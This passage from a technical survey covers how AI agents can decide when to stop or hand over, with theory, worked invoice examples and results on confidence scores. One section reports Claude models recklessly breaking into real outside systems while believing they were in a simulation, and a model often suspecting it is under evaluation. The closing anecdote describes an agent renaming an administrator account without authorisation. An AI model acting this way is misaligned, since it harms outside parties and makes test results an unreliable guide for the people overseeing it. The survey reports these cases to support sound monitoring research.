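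The learner never observes a cost, and the expert need not be good. For Company A, the accountants would have to carry out the runs themselves, using the same tools as the agent. Its existing data is unsuitable because an agent carried out those runs and the accountants only marked them. Goel and colleagues consider cases such as driving, where a company's own cars record the steering but public dashcam footage from a new city shows only what drivers saw.

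The learner returns a selective policy $(\pi,\tau)$, which follows $\pi$ until the stopping time $\tau$. It must be complete, meaning that it stops early in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of runs in the training environment. It must also be sound, meaning that its stopped regret in the test environment is at most $\varepsilon$. Stopped regret is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h<\tau}c_h\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h<\tau}c_h\Big],$$

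where $c_h$ is the cost of step $h$ and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. Both terms count costs only up to the stop, so the agent is compared with an expert who halts under the same rule. An agent that always stops is sound and useless.

### The cost of certifying each step

The obvious approach is to run Rejectron separately for each step and halt at the first state it rejects. If each of the $H$ problems has tolerance $\gamma$, adding up the chances of a stop or a mistake gives

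$$\text{stopping rate}\le 3H\gamma,\qquad \text{stopped regret}\le 2C_{\max}H\gamma,$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest total cost of one run. To keep both below a fixed target, $\gamma$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/H$. Rejectron's need for examples grows as $1/\gamma^2$, and a run supplies only one example of each step, so the number of runs grows as $H^2$. A 50-step task needs 2,500 times as many runs as a single decision. If 1,000 recordings were enough for one decision, the company would need 2.5 million.

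Most of that effort is unnecessary because, as in imitation learning without distribution shift, the agent's first departure from the expert is what matters. The stopping rule only has to act before that departure, so it can treat the whole run as one case.

### SeqRejectron line by line

The algorithm of Goel and colleagues, SeqRejectron, does this for deterministic policies as follows.

1. Keep every policy in a finite class $\Pi$ that matches all the expert's recorded actions in the training environment. This is the version space.
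2. Pick any policy in the version space as the base policy $\pi_0$, which will do the acting.
3. Use the unlabelled test runs to build a probability distribution over small sets of "validators", which are other policies from the version space.
4. Draw several sets from that distribution and pool them. For 95% confidence, the algorithm draws seven.
5. Run the base policy. Before each action, check what every validator would do in the current state, and stop at the first disagreement.

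In a five-step example, three policies all open the invoice, look up the purchase order and check the delivery record. At step 4 the base policy posts the printed amount, and at step 5 it schedules the payment. The currency policy differs only on foreign invoices, where it posts the amount converted to euros. The review policy differs only when the posted entry is still a draft, when it requests a review instead of scheduling the payment. Company A had no foreign invoices and no drafts, so its recordings fit all three.

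Company B records four runs by its accountants. The recordings show whether an invoice is foreign and whether an entry is a draft, but not the amount posted.

| Recording | Foreign invoice | Draft entry | Currency policy first disagrees | Review policy first disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | step 4 | step 5 |
| 2 | no | yes | never | step 5 |
| 3 | yes | no | step 4 | never |
| 4 | no | no | never | never |

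Suppose the agent meets an invoice like the one in recording 1. With both alternative policies as validators, it completes three steps and halts before posting. This is just in time if the accountants follow the currency policy, one step early if they follow the review policy, and unnecessary if they follow the base policy. With only the review policy as a validator, the agent would post the unconverted amount and halt one step later, which is too late if the accountants convert the amount.

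Using the entire version space as validators would rule out late stops, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity strategy. But the bound on needless stops would then grow with the number of policies in the class, whereas with a small set of validators it grows with the logarithm of that number.

### Why a few validators are enough

A validator set is late for a policy $\pi$ on a recording if $\pi$ disagrees with the base policy strictly before any validator does. The key lemma is that for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution over sets of at most $K=\lceil1/\rho\rceil$ validators such that, for every $\pi$ in the version space, the expected share of recordings on which the set is late is at most $\rho$. The expert's policy is in the version space, so the bound holds for it even though it is unknown.

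The proof uses a game in which a challenger picks a distribution $p$ over policies and an opponent picks a distribution $q$ over validator sets. The challenger's payoff is the expected share of recordings on which the opponent's set is late.

Suppose first that the challenger must reveal $p$ before the opponent chooses. The opponent can then draw $K$ validators independently from $p$, so the validators and the challenger's policy are $K+1$ draws from the same distribution. On any recording, at most one draw can disagree strictly first, and each is equally likely to do so. The challenger's policy therefore disagrees strictly first with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, which is less than $\rho$.

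Now suppose the opponent must choose first. This doesn't help the challenger, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise loses nothing by revealing a strategy first in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. So there is a single $q$ that keeps the payoff below $\rho$ against every challenger, including one who always picks the expert's policy.

The four recordings show why $q$ may have to be random. Suppose there is room for only one validator. If the accountants follow the review policy, the currency policy is late on recording 2, a rate of 25%. If they follow the currency policy, the review policy is late on recordings 1 and 3, a rate of 50%. Drawing the currency policy with probability 2/3 and the review policy with probability 1/3 makes the expected rate 1/6 in both cases. For $K=1$, the lemma guarantees only that the expected rate is at most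 1/2.

The exchangeable objects in this proof are the policies that the algorithm draws, whereas in conformal calibration they are runs, so the proof holds however different Company B is. The number of validators in a set doesn't depend on the length of a run or the size of the class.

### The guarantee for deterministic policies

The main theorem involves a complexity term,

$$Z=\big(\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil\,\lceil2/\eta\rceil+1\big)\ln|\Pi|+\ln(5/\delta),$$

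where the developer chooses $\eta$. If the expert's policy is in $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{stopping rate}\le\frac{2Z}{m},\qquad\text{stopped regret}\le C_{\max}\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

leaving out a small term for computational error. The first bound is for the training environment and the second for the test environment. A smaller $\eta$ makes late stops rarer but adds validators, which makes needless stops more likely.

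The proof has a part for each environment and a step that carries the results over to the agent. The validators and the base policy all match the expert on the $m$ labelled runs, so no validator disagrees with the base policy there. There are at most $|\Pi|^{K+1}$ ways to choose a base policy and $K$ validators, where $K$ now counts the pooled validators. With enough runs, it is unlikely that any choice with a high stopping rate would show no stops. For the test environment, the algorithm applies the lemma with $\rho=\eta/2$. The probability that a randomly drawn set is late on more than a share $\eta$ of the recordings is then less than one half. The pooled set can be late that often only if every set in it is.

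These facts concern runs in which the expert acts, and the agent's actions change what it sees. But the agent and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance that the disagreement comes before the stop is the same whichever of them is acting. A run adds at most $C_{\max}$ to stopped regret if the disagreement comes before the stop, and nothing otherwise. The bound holds for any cost function with that maximum, so the learner doesn't need to observe costs.

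With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled runs, both bounds shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, so halving them takes about four times as many runs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a lower bound for single decisions which shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The table gives the bounds for 1,000 candidate policies, $\delta=5\%$ and $C_{\max}=1$, with $\eta$ set as the paper recommends.

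| Runs of each kind | Validators, at most | Stopping rate at Company A, at most | Stopped regret at Company B, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 | 63% | no useful limit |
| 10,000 | 84 | 12% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 826 | 1.1% | 4.8% |

These figures are the same for runs of five steps and of 5,000, which improves on the step-by-step method. But a company with 500 runs still has far too few, and 1,000 policies is a tiny class. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ policies. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 million, so the bounds would give no useful guarantee until the company had hundreds of millions of runs. The bounds also depend on the length of the run again if each step has its own separate rule, as in the result of Foster and colleagues for imitation without shift.

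Like the error bound in PQ learning, the soundness bound averages over all runs, including those that stop early, so it guarantees little about the finished runs if few runs finish.

### Stops at the new company

SeqRejectron doesn't limit how often the agent stops at Company B. Goel and colleagues can bound that rate only by adding the total-variation distance between the expert's state sequences in the two environments, which is usually large for long runs. If each of 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of producing a state that never occurs at Company A, 64% of runs contain at least one such state, so the distance is at least 64%. At Company B, every run involves a new supplier or a new accounting system, so the distance is close to 100% and the bound would hold even if the agent stopped on nearly every run.

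A step in their derivation suggests a more practical check. The agent's stopping rate at Company B is at most the rate at which the validators would stop the expert there, plus the chance of a late stop. Company B can estimate the expert's stopping rate before deployment by replaying unlabelled recordings of its accountants. It has to set some recordings aside for this, because those used to choose the validators would give a biased estimate. If the validators would stop 95% of the accountants' runs, the company learns that the agent would be nearly useless there.

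### Experts who act partly at random

Stopping at the first disagreement makes little sense when policies are random. Suppose the base policy posts an entry with probability 90% and a validator with probability 80%. The difference is small at any single step, but it adds up over a run.

For this case, Goel and colleagues measure the gap at each step by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$d_H^2(p,q)=1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)},$$

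which is 0 for identical distributions over actions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. The agent stops once the running total for any validator exceeds a threshold $\theta$. In the example each step adds about 0.01, so with $\theta=0.2$ the agent halts at step 20. The base policy is now the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, and the version space contains every policy that comes close to it by that measure.

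The resulting rates are much slower. Reaching a stopping rate and a stopped regret of order $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ labelled runs and $1/\varepsilon^4$ unlabelled ones, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 32 times as many labelled runs. The length of the run affects these figures only through the total cost and the size of the class.

Some slowdown is unavoidable. Goel and colleagues prove that even a single random decision can require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples if the learner must return a policy from the class. In their construction, Company B receives only $d$ known types of invoice, which together make up a share $2\varepsilon$ of Company A's invoices. On each type, the expert slightly favours one of two actions, choosing it with probability $1/2+4\varepsilon$. A learner that may reject only a share $\varepsilon$ of Company A's invoices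 must accept at least half of these types. Detecting the expert's preference takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples of each type, and each type makes up a share $2\varepsilon/d$ of the data, so the learner needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples. Whether longer runs require the fifth power is an open question.

### A class that lacks the expert

The deterministic theorem assumes that some policy in the class matches the expert exactly. To relax this, Goel and colleagues take the policy in the class that comes closest to the expert. They write $\Delta$ for its chance of departing from the expert at some point in a run, in whichever environment that chance is higher. A modified algorithm lets validators contradict some of the labelled runs at a penalty. Its stopping rate and stopped regret (as a share of $C_{\max}$) are then of order

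$$\sqrt{\Delta}+\left(\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{m}\right)^{1/5}+\left(\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The square root loosens the bound considerably because $\Delta$ covers a whole run. If the best policy independently departs from the expert in 0.1% of steps, it departs at least once in 4.9% of 50-step runs. Ignoring constants, the bound then cannot fall below about 22%, the square root of 4.9%, however much data the company collects. The guarantee also holds only on average over the choice of validators. Pooling several sets, as the original algorithm does, would multiply the error from the imperfect class.

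The same method allows the experts to differ between the two environments, such as Company A's accountants and Company B's. The policy class must contain one policy that is close to A's accountants at Company A and to B's accountants at Company B.

Whether the agent stops at software licences, which the two companies treat differently, depends on the policy class. If no policy in the class can vary with the accounting system, none can match both companies' accountants, and the agent may book every licence wrongly without any validator stopping it. If policies can vary with the accounting system, one that matches both groups may exist, and it can serve as a validator that stops the agent at licences. But such a class probably also contains policies that copy Company A's accountants at Company A and do something different with every invoice at Company B. These policies fit the labelled runs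 equally well, and including a few of them among the validators would halt the agent at its first screen, making it perfectly sound but unable to finish a run. The developer has to decide which differences between the companies could matter, because this can't be determined from the unlabelled recordings.

### When the expert takes over

Stopped regret excludes everything after the stop, so an agent could satisfy the bound and still leave problems for someone else to fix. Suppose it closes the accounting period at step 11 and halts at step 12. Closing the period adds no cost itself, but an accountant may need hours to reopen it. Goel and colleagues therefore also define switched regret, in which the agent acts until $\tau$, the expert finishes the run, and the total cost is compared with that of a run done entirely by the expert.

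For deterministic policies, the earlier bound also covers switched regret, because a run that stops in time and passes to the expert is exactly the run the expert would have produced. For random policies, the rates are sometimes better than for stopped regret. If the expert's random choices have little effect on the expected total cost, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled runs and $1/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled runs are enough, and the labelled figure matches the lower bound. It is odd that switched regret, the more demanding guarantee, should need less data, and Goel and colleagues regard this as a gap in their analysis of stopped regret.

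Switched regret assumes that the expert carries on normally from wherever the agent stopped. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a stronger coding model takes over from a weaker one partway through a task, using 500 real software issues and two pairs of models. The table shows the share of issues solved among runs with a handover.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
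|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model takes over with the full transcript | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model takes over with the edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The stronger model recovered less than half of the quality gap when given the full transcript. For the Claude pair, discarding the weaker model's work and starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing it.

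This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset steps, when the weaker model may already have gone wrong, and a good stopping rule should hand over before that. The comparison between the middle rows is more troubling. Both handover rules left the same kind of partly edited files, and they differed only in whether the stronger model saw the transcript. The theory treats two runs that reach the same state as interchangeable, but a language model's state includes the transcript, and the expert would never have produced the other model's transcript itself.

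### Deferring part of a sequence

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) also gives a theory of handing over partway through a sequence, but without distribution shift. It trains a rejector, a separate model that decides which parts of an output an expert should produce instead of a cheaper model. In one-time deferral, the rejector uses the input to pick a point after which the expert completes the sequence. In token-level deferral, it decides at every position, and control can return to the cheaper model afterwards. With token-level deferral, an invoice agent could ask an accountant about call 12 and then make call 13 itself, which SeqRejectron doesn't allow.

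The rejector learns from labelled examples by minimising the model's errors plus a penalty for using the expert. Rayan and Tewari replace this objective with one that is easier to optimise, and prove that minimising the replacement also minimises the original as the data grow. For finite samples, they bound how far the learned rejector falls short of the best possible one. This does not guarantee soundness, because the best rejector may let many errors through if the penalty for deferring is high. All the bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

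Rayan and Tewari compared methods by the area under a curve of loss against the number of deferred tokens, where smaller is better. On routes through 50 cities, a neural network started the tour and an exact solver finished it. One-time deferral improved on random deferral by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best method that deferred whole tours. On news summaries, token-level deferral improved on random deferral by 7.6%, and one-time deferral by 2.4% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Deferring whole summaries hardly helped. One-time deferral worked better with a coarser grid of possible handover points than with a handover allowed at every position. Rayan and Tewari expected this, since neighbouring points differ too little to be worth telling apart.

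### A simulated landing and the missing computation

Goel and colleagues tested their stopping rule on LunarLander, a simulation in which a controller lands a spacecraft. The training environment had no wind, while the test environment had wind from one side and a stronger initial push. Each of 20 trials used 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled runs. With a threshold of $\theta=2$, the agent almost never handed control to the expert in calm conditions but often did in wind, and the expert's takeover kept the total cost below that of the learned policy acting alone. Adding validators made handovers more frequent, but the effect soon levelled off.

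The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the experiment replaced the game with a shortcut. It sampled policies roughly consistent with the labelled runs and kept the three that disagreed most with the base policy on the test runs. The chosen threshold, $\theta=2$, is also too large for the theorem to be informative. The theorem limits the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's and the expert's stopped runs to $3(\theta+\eta)$, which is more than 6 at this threshold, but that distance cannot exceed 1.

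The shortcut was necessary because nobody knows how to run the full algorithm on a large class. For deterministic policies, a computer can solve the game by repeated play, but the simplest version keeps a weight for every policy in the version space. Goel and colleagues avoid this by reducing each round to multiple-instance learning, where a group of examples counts as positive if at least one member does. Here the group is the first few states of a run, and it is positive if a policy disagrees with the base policy in any of them. They say a practical solver may not exist. The step-by-step method needs only a more standard solver, but it incurs the factor $H^2$. They have no comparable reduction for random policies, and they leave the computation for imperfect classes to future work.

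A developer could imitate this idea by fine-tuning several copies of a language model on the same expert runs and halting whenever the copies propose different calls. But unless the copies were chosen by solving the game, the lemma does not limit how often they would all agree on a call the expert would not make.

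## How well confidence scores pick out wrong actions in practice

A certified threshold limits errors among accepted actions, but how many it accepts depends on how well the score ranks right actions above wrong ones. Suppose 70% of an agent's runs succeed and the company allows at most 5% of accepted runs to fail. The table shows the highest possible coverage, assuming the scores of successful and failed runs follow two bell curves of equal width and the company knows both curves exactly.

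| AUROC of the score | Highest coverage at 5% selective risk |
|---|---|
| 60% | practically 0% |
| 70% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 100% | 74% |

The verifiers in the *E-valuator* experiments had AUROCs between 59% and 70%. With an AUROC of 70%, Company A would need nearly 5,000 labelled runs to collect the 59 accepted runs that a 5% certificate requires, and all 59 would have to succeed.

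### The gap to a perfect ranking

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real confidence scores with an ideal score that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a classifier gets a share $a$ of all inputs right, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 100% up to $c=a$ and $a/c$ beyond that. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the ideal accuracy minus the real one. For example, if an agent gets 900 of 1,000 calls right and its 800 most confident calls include 24 errors, its accuracy at 80% coverage is 97%. The ideal is 100%, so the gap is 3 points.

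Part of this gap is beyond the reach of any score. Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that the answer to input $x$ is right, $A$ the inputs that the real score accepts, and $A^*$ the same share of inputs with the highest values of $\eta$. Then

$$\Delta(c)=\Big(\text{ideal accuracy}-\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid A^*]\Big)+\Big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid A^*]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid A]\Big).$$

The second bracket is the ranking error, which a better score could remove. The first bracket remains even if the company knows every $\eta(x)$. For example, if each call has exactly a 90% chance of being right, accuracy is 90% at every coverage level.

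Rabanser and Papernot attribute the first bracket to noise in the correct answers and to a model too simple to learn the best rule. They add sampling noise and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift, which makes five sources in all. The list is useful for diagnosis, but their formal bound fails as written. For example, if a classifier always answers yes, and yes is right 10% of the time whatever the input, its gap at 10% coverage is 90 points. The bound's noise term is only 10 points, and its other two terms are zero under their definitions.

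### Why temperature scaling hardly helps

Temperature scaling is the usual fix for an overconfident classifier. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, chosen on labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy. With two classes, this never changes how the inputs rank by confidence, so at any coverage the system accepts the same inputs as before.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature $T$ can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first input has the higher confidence at $T=1$ (57.6% against 51.2%), but the second does at $T=3$ (42.8% against 41.1%). They argue informally that such swaps are rare, and their measurements on CIFAR-100 support this. The figures in the table come from Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025),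 which covers the same experiments. The gap is an average over all coverage levels, and calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Score | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 8.6 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 8.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
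| Self-adaptive training | 8.1 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely narrowed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced both modestly. The ensemble narrowed the gap most, but it also changes the answers, so better ranking may not explain all of the improvement.

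A developer can test whether a confidence score has room for improvement by training a second model to predict the first model's errors from its internal features. If the second model predicts those errors better than the score does, the score omits useful information that the features contain. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, ordinary confidence had little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 but a lot on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. The ensemble had little room for improvement on any of them. The test needs labelled errors, which accumulate slowly when an agent makes few mistakes.

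They also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The average gap was 10.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 8.2 for the 12-billion one. The smaller model's gap was 1.8 points on the quarter of questions where humans and language models agreed most, and 31.6 on the quarter where they agreed least. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to noise in the answers, but questions that cause disagreement are probably also harder, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

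### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested a real distribution shift using Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for cancer in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The gap widened, as it did when they corrupted ordinary photographs more severely. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs under these shifts.

The gap alone doesn't quite establish that, because it also grows when accuracy falls. A score that ranks inputs at random has an average gap of $-a\ln a$, which is 9.5 points at 90% accuracy and 25 points at 70%. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a bad ranking. It tested several uncertainty scores on Camelyon17, and with one of them, accuracy fell as the system rejected more images, so the rejected images were more often classified correctly than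 the ones it kept. With the paper's own method, accuracy rose with rejection.

*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports conformal results for the same kind of move. Its models classify images by comparing them with written labels, without training on the task. With only two labels, a prediction set contains either one label, which decides the case, or both. The last two columns below are calculated from the published set coverage, average set size and deferral rate, assuming no set is empty.

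| Model and method | Set coverage | Images with a single answer | Single answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, split conformal | 94.5% | 28% | 20% |
| BiomedCLIP, the paper's method (CALCoDe) | 98.1% | 21% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, split conformal | 89.2% | 20% | 54% |
| OpenAI CLIP, CALCoDe | 98.6% | 3% | about 47% |

The last row has the best set coverage but is useless for making decisions, because the system decides only 3% of cases and does about as well on them as random guessing. A third method, Conf-OT, reached 100% set coverage with both models by putting both labels in every set. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images, ranks cases well enough for CALCoDe to be of some use, but with a 7.5% error rate, the system abstains on nearly four in five images.

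### Confidence during an agent's run

An agent's confidence has to be useful while the run is still going. Lin and colleagues asked four models, after every step, for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, and two played ALFWorld, a simulated household game, for up to 50 steps. Lin and colleagues also fitted a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone.

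The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate among runs that had reached that stage, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Runs that succeed | Early steps | Late steps | Better at ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −10 | +29 | no clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +25 | +61 | stated confidence |
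| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −12 | +42 | step number |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30 | +83 | step number |

All four models were badly overconfident late in a run, although the figure for Gemini rests on only 13 late steps. A run still going at step 45 has usually got stuck. On ALFWorld, the easiest task type averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. A high step number is therefore a sign of likely failure, but the models apparently don't take it into account.

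Averaging calibration error over all steps hides how much it changes from step to step. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 points at step 1 and overconfident by 32 at step 6, yet its pooled calibration error was 12.5 points. Lin and colleagues recalibrated its confidence scores with a single increasing function fitted to all steps together. The pooled error dropped to 2.8 points, but the overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. A monitor that relied on the pooled figure would be most wrong in late steps, when a stuck agent is most likely to need stopping.

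Llama's confidence had an AUROC of 29%, so higher confidence was a sign of failure. The step number alone had an AUROC of 77%. Llama's low score may come partly from comparing steps at different stages of a run, because its average forecast rose from about 60% to above 80% during a run, and most late steps come from failing runs. Its AUROC for runs compared at the same step could therefore be higher than 29%. But a monitor with one fixed threshold for all steps also compares steps across stages, so it would be fully affected. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error to nearly zero by replacing every forecast with roughly the same number, 11%, the success rate averaged over steps, so the recalibrated forecasts can't be used to distinguish one run from another.

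More labels didn't solve this either. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve on the calibration of the raw forecasts, and 200 almost always were. But the AUROC of the step-number baseline stayed near 56% no matter how many runs Lin and colleagues used to fit it.

Confidence in single actions was no better at identifying the first mistake. ALFWorld includes a planner that can compute the distance to the goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first step that increased it. On average, this step came 35% of the way through the run for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the models' average confidence in it was 86% and 84%, respectively. Llama's steps were right about 96% of the time and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points lower, so its average confidence over all steps was also near 84%. By this rough calculation, Llama was no less confident in its first error than in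 its average step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to its earlier distance from the goal, but at most a tenth of them succeeded because the detour used up too many steps.

The long runs come from two small open-weight models in one simulated game. Gemini, the only frontier model, was tested on runs averaging 2.7 steps, where the step number carries almost no information. So it remains unclear how well a stronger model's confidence would pick out wrong actions over 50 steps, and a developer should compare it with the step number as a baseline before using it to set a threshold.

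### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Newer agents also differ in how useful their confidence is. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, gives a verdict and states its confidence, and an oversight rule determines which verdicts go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were right about equally often (72.8% and 72.5% of cases), but for agent and clinicians together to qualify at 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

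These shares depend on more than ranking. If clinicians never erred, sending them a random 12% or 13% of cases would raise the average to 76%. The reported shares are much higher, presumably because they include allowances for clinicians' errors and for the limited number of test cases. The difference between the two agents is still large enough to matter to anyone paying for the review, and comparing their accuracy would not have revealed it.

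These audits usually involve cases where a right verdict exists, whereas *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether language models decline to answer when a question has no good answer, for instance because it rests on a false premise or omits necessary information. Across 20 datasets and 20 models, larger models were hardly better at this, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. An invoice agent has the same problem when a purchase order is missing. However, the benchmark covers only single questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not describe current agents.

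### Failure detectors for robots

Robot researchers often detect failures from the robot's observations or the policy's internal features rather than from stated confidence. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. At each moment, it computes a single score for how unfamiliar the policy's observations and actions are. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds an upper limit, which it sets by conformal calibration and which varies over the course of the run.

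*SAFE* (2025) is for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It trains a small network on the model's internal features from successful and failed runs, then tests it on tasks that include some not used in training. It calibrates a threshold that varies over time.

A limit that varies by step suits the drift that Lin and colleagues found, because it compares a run at step 45 with successful runs at step 45 instead of with runs at all steps. Few of an office agent's successful runs may last that long, so the limit at late steps would be based on little data. The conformal guarantee in both methods, like the guarantee in *E-valuator*, limits only false alarms.

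### Agents that misjudge whether a situation is real

All these scores need calibration runs, which developers often collect in tests. Test runs and real-use runs are exchangeable only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Two findings from 2026 give reason to check whether it does.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment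 evaluation.

Suppose the invoice agent makes errors in 0.2% of accepted calls when it suspects a test and in 3% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of calibration runs, its measured selective risk is about 0.3%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real runs, the risk rises to about 2.7%, about nine times as high, even if the invoices are the same.

If developers could tell which runs contained the suspicion, they could reweight the calibration runs as for any covariate shift. Each run without suspicion would get a weight of 22.5, and 500 runs would be about as informative as 25 unweighted ones. But an agent may not write its suspicion down, and a confidence score that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of run can't correct for the shift.

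The cybersecurity incidents point to a second problem, with the labels. Breaking into a server may be the correct action in a simulated network, and a grader would mark it as correct, but doing the same to a real company is a serious error. A confidence score fitted to the simulated runs would then be high for the real break-in too. More simulated runs would reinforce the mistake unless the test set also included situations where the agent should notice that the target is real and stop.

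Neither finding shows that any published guarantee has failed. The four incidents don't establish an error rate, they happened during tests rather than ordinary use, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them. The 96% figure measures how often the model raised a possibility, not how often it believed it or acted on it. The figure also comes from alignment evaluations, which may look much more like tests than a folder of invoices does. Suspicion would not violate exchangeability if it were equally common in real use and had the same effects there.

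Company A can avoid most of the difficulty by recording the agent's ordinary work and having accountants mark a random sample afterwards. The agent then has no cue that separates the marked runs from the others. This works only once the agent is handling real invoices, so the first certificate still has to come from tests or from a period in which people approve every payment.

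## What stopping costs and whether it is safe

Most of the theorems so far assign little or no penalty to abstaining once the inputs have shifted. PQ learning limits rejections on the original distribution but not on the shifted one, learners that face injected inputs aren't penalized for abstaining on them, and stopped regret, unlike switched regret, ignores everything after the halt. These conventions suit a cheque reader, because rejecting a cheque doesn't change it, but an agent that halts leaves in place any changes it has already made.

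If the invoice agent halts just before a payment, the money is still in the bank and an accountant can release it later. But suppose the agent records a €1,000 invoice as two linked ledger entries, an expense and a debt to the supplier, and halts after entering only the expense. The books no longer balance, and the supplier is missing from the list of debts to pay.

### Safe and unsafe stopping points

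Chow's rule compares the expected cost of an error with a fixed cost of abstaining, but an agent's cost of abstaining depends on when it stops. Suppose an agent has two accounting entries to make, and the second has a 10% chance of a €200 error, an expected cost of €20. Stopping for a review costs €4 before the first entry and €40 after it, because the accountant then has to work out what is missing. The agent should stop if it detects the risk before the first entry, but continue if it detects it only afterwards. A rule that halts at the first disagreement, such as SeqRejectron, does not account for this difference.

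*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Looking up a purchase order changes nothing. Deleting a draft exactly reverses creating it. A sent email cannot be undone, but a correction can compensate for it, with some drawbacks. A settled payment may allow neither reversal nor compensation. Better planning cannot make an action easier to undo after the agent has taken it, so the only remedies are to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

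An agent can stop in four ways, and each requires something different from its environment.

| Way of stopping | What the environment must provide | How it can fail for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to start | The task can wait, or someone else can do it | The payment is due today |
| Pausing | The situation stays valid during the wait | A colleague changes the purchase order |
| Reverting | Every change has an inverse or an acceptable compensation | The supplier has already received the money |
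| Handing over | A competent person is available and can see what the agent did | The accountant finds one unexplained entry |

A pause can do harm even when it looks harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague for a file location. The agent renamed its own administrator account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply, and nobody restored the account name.

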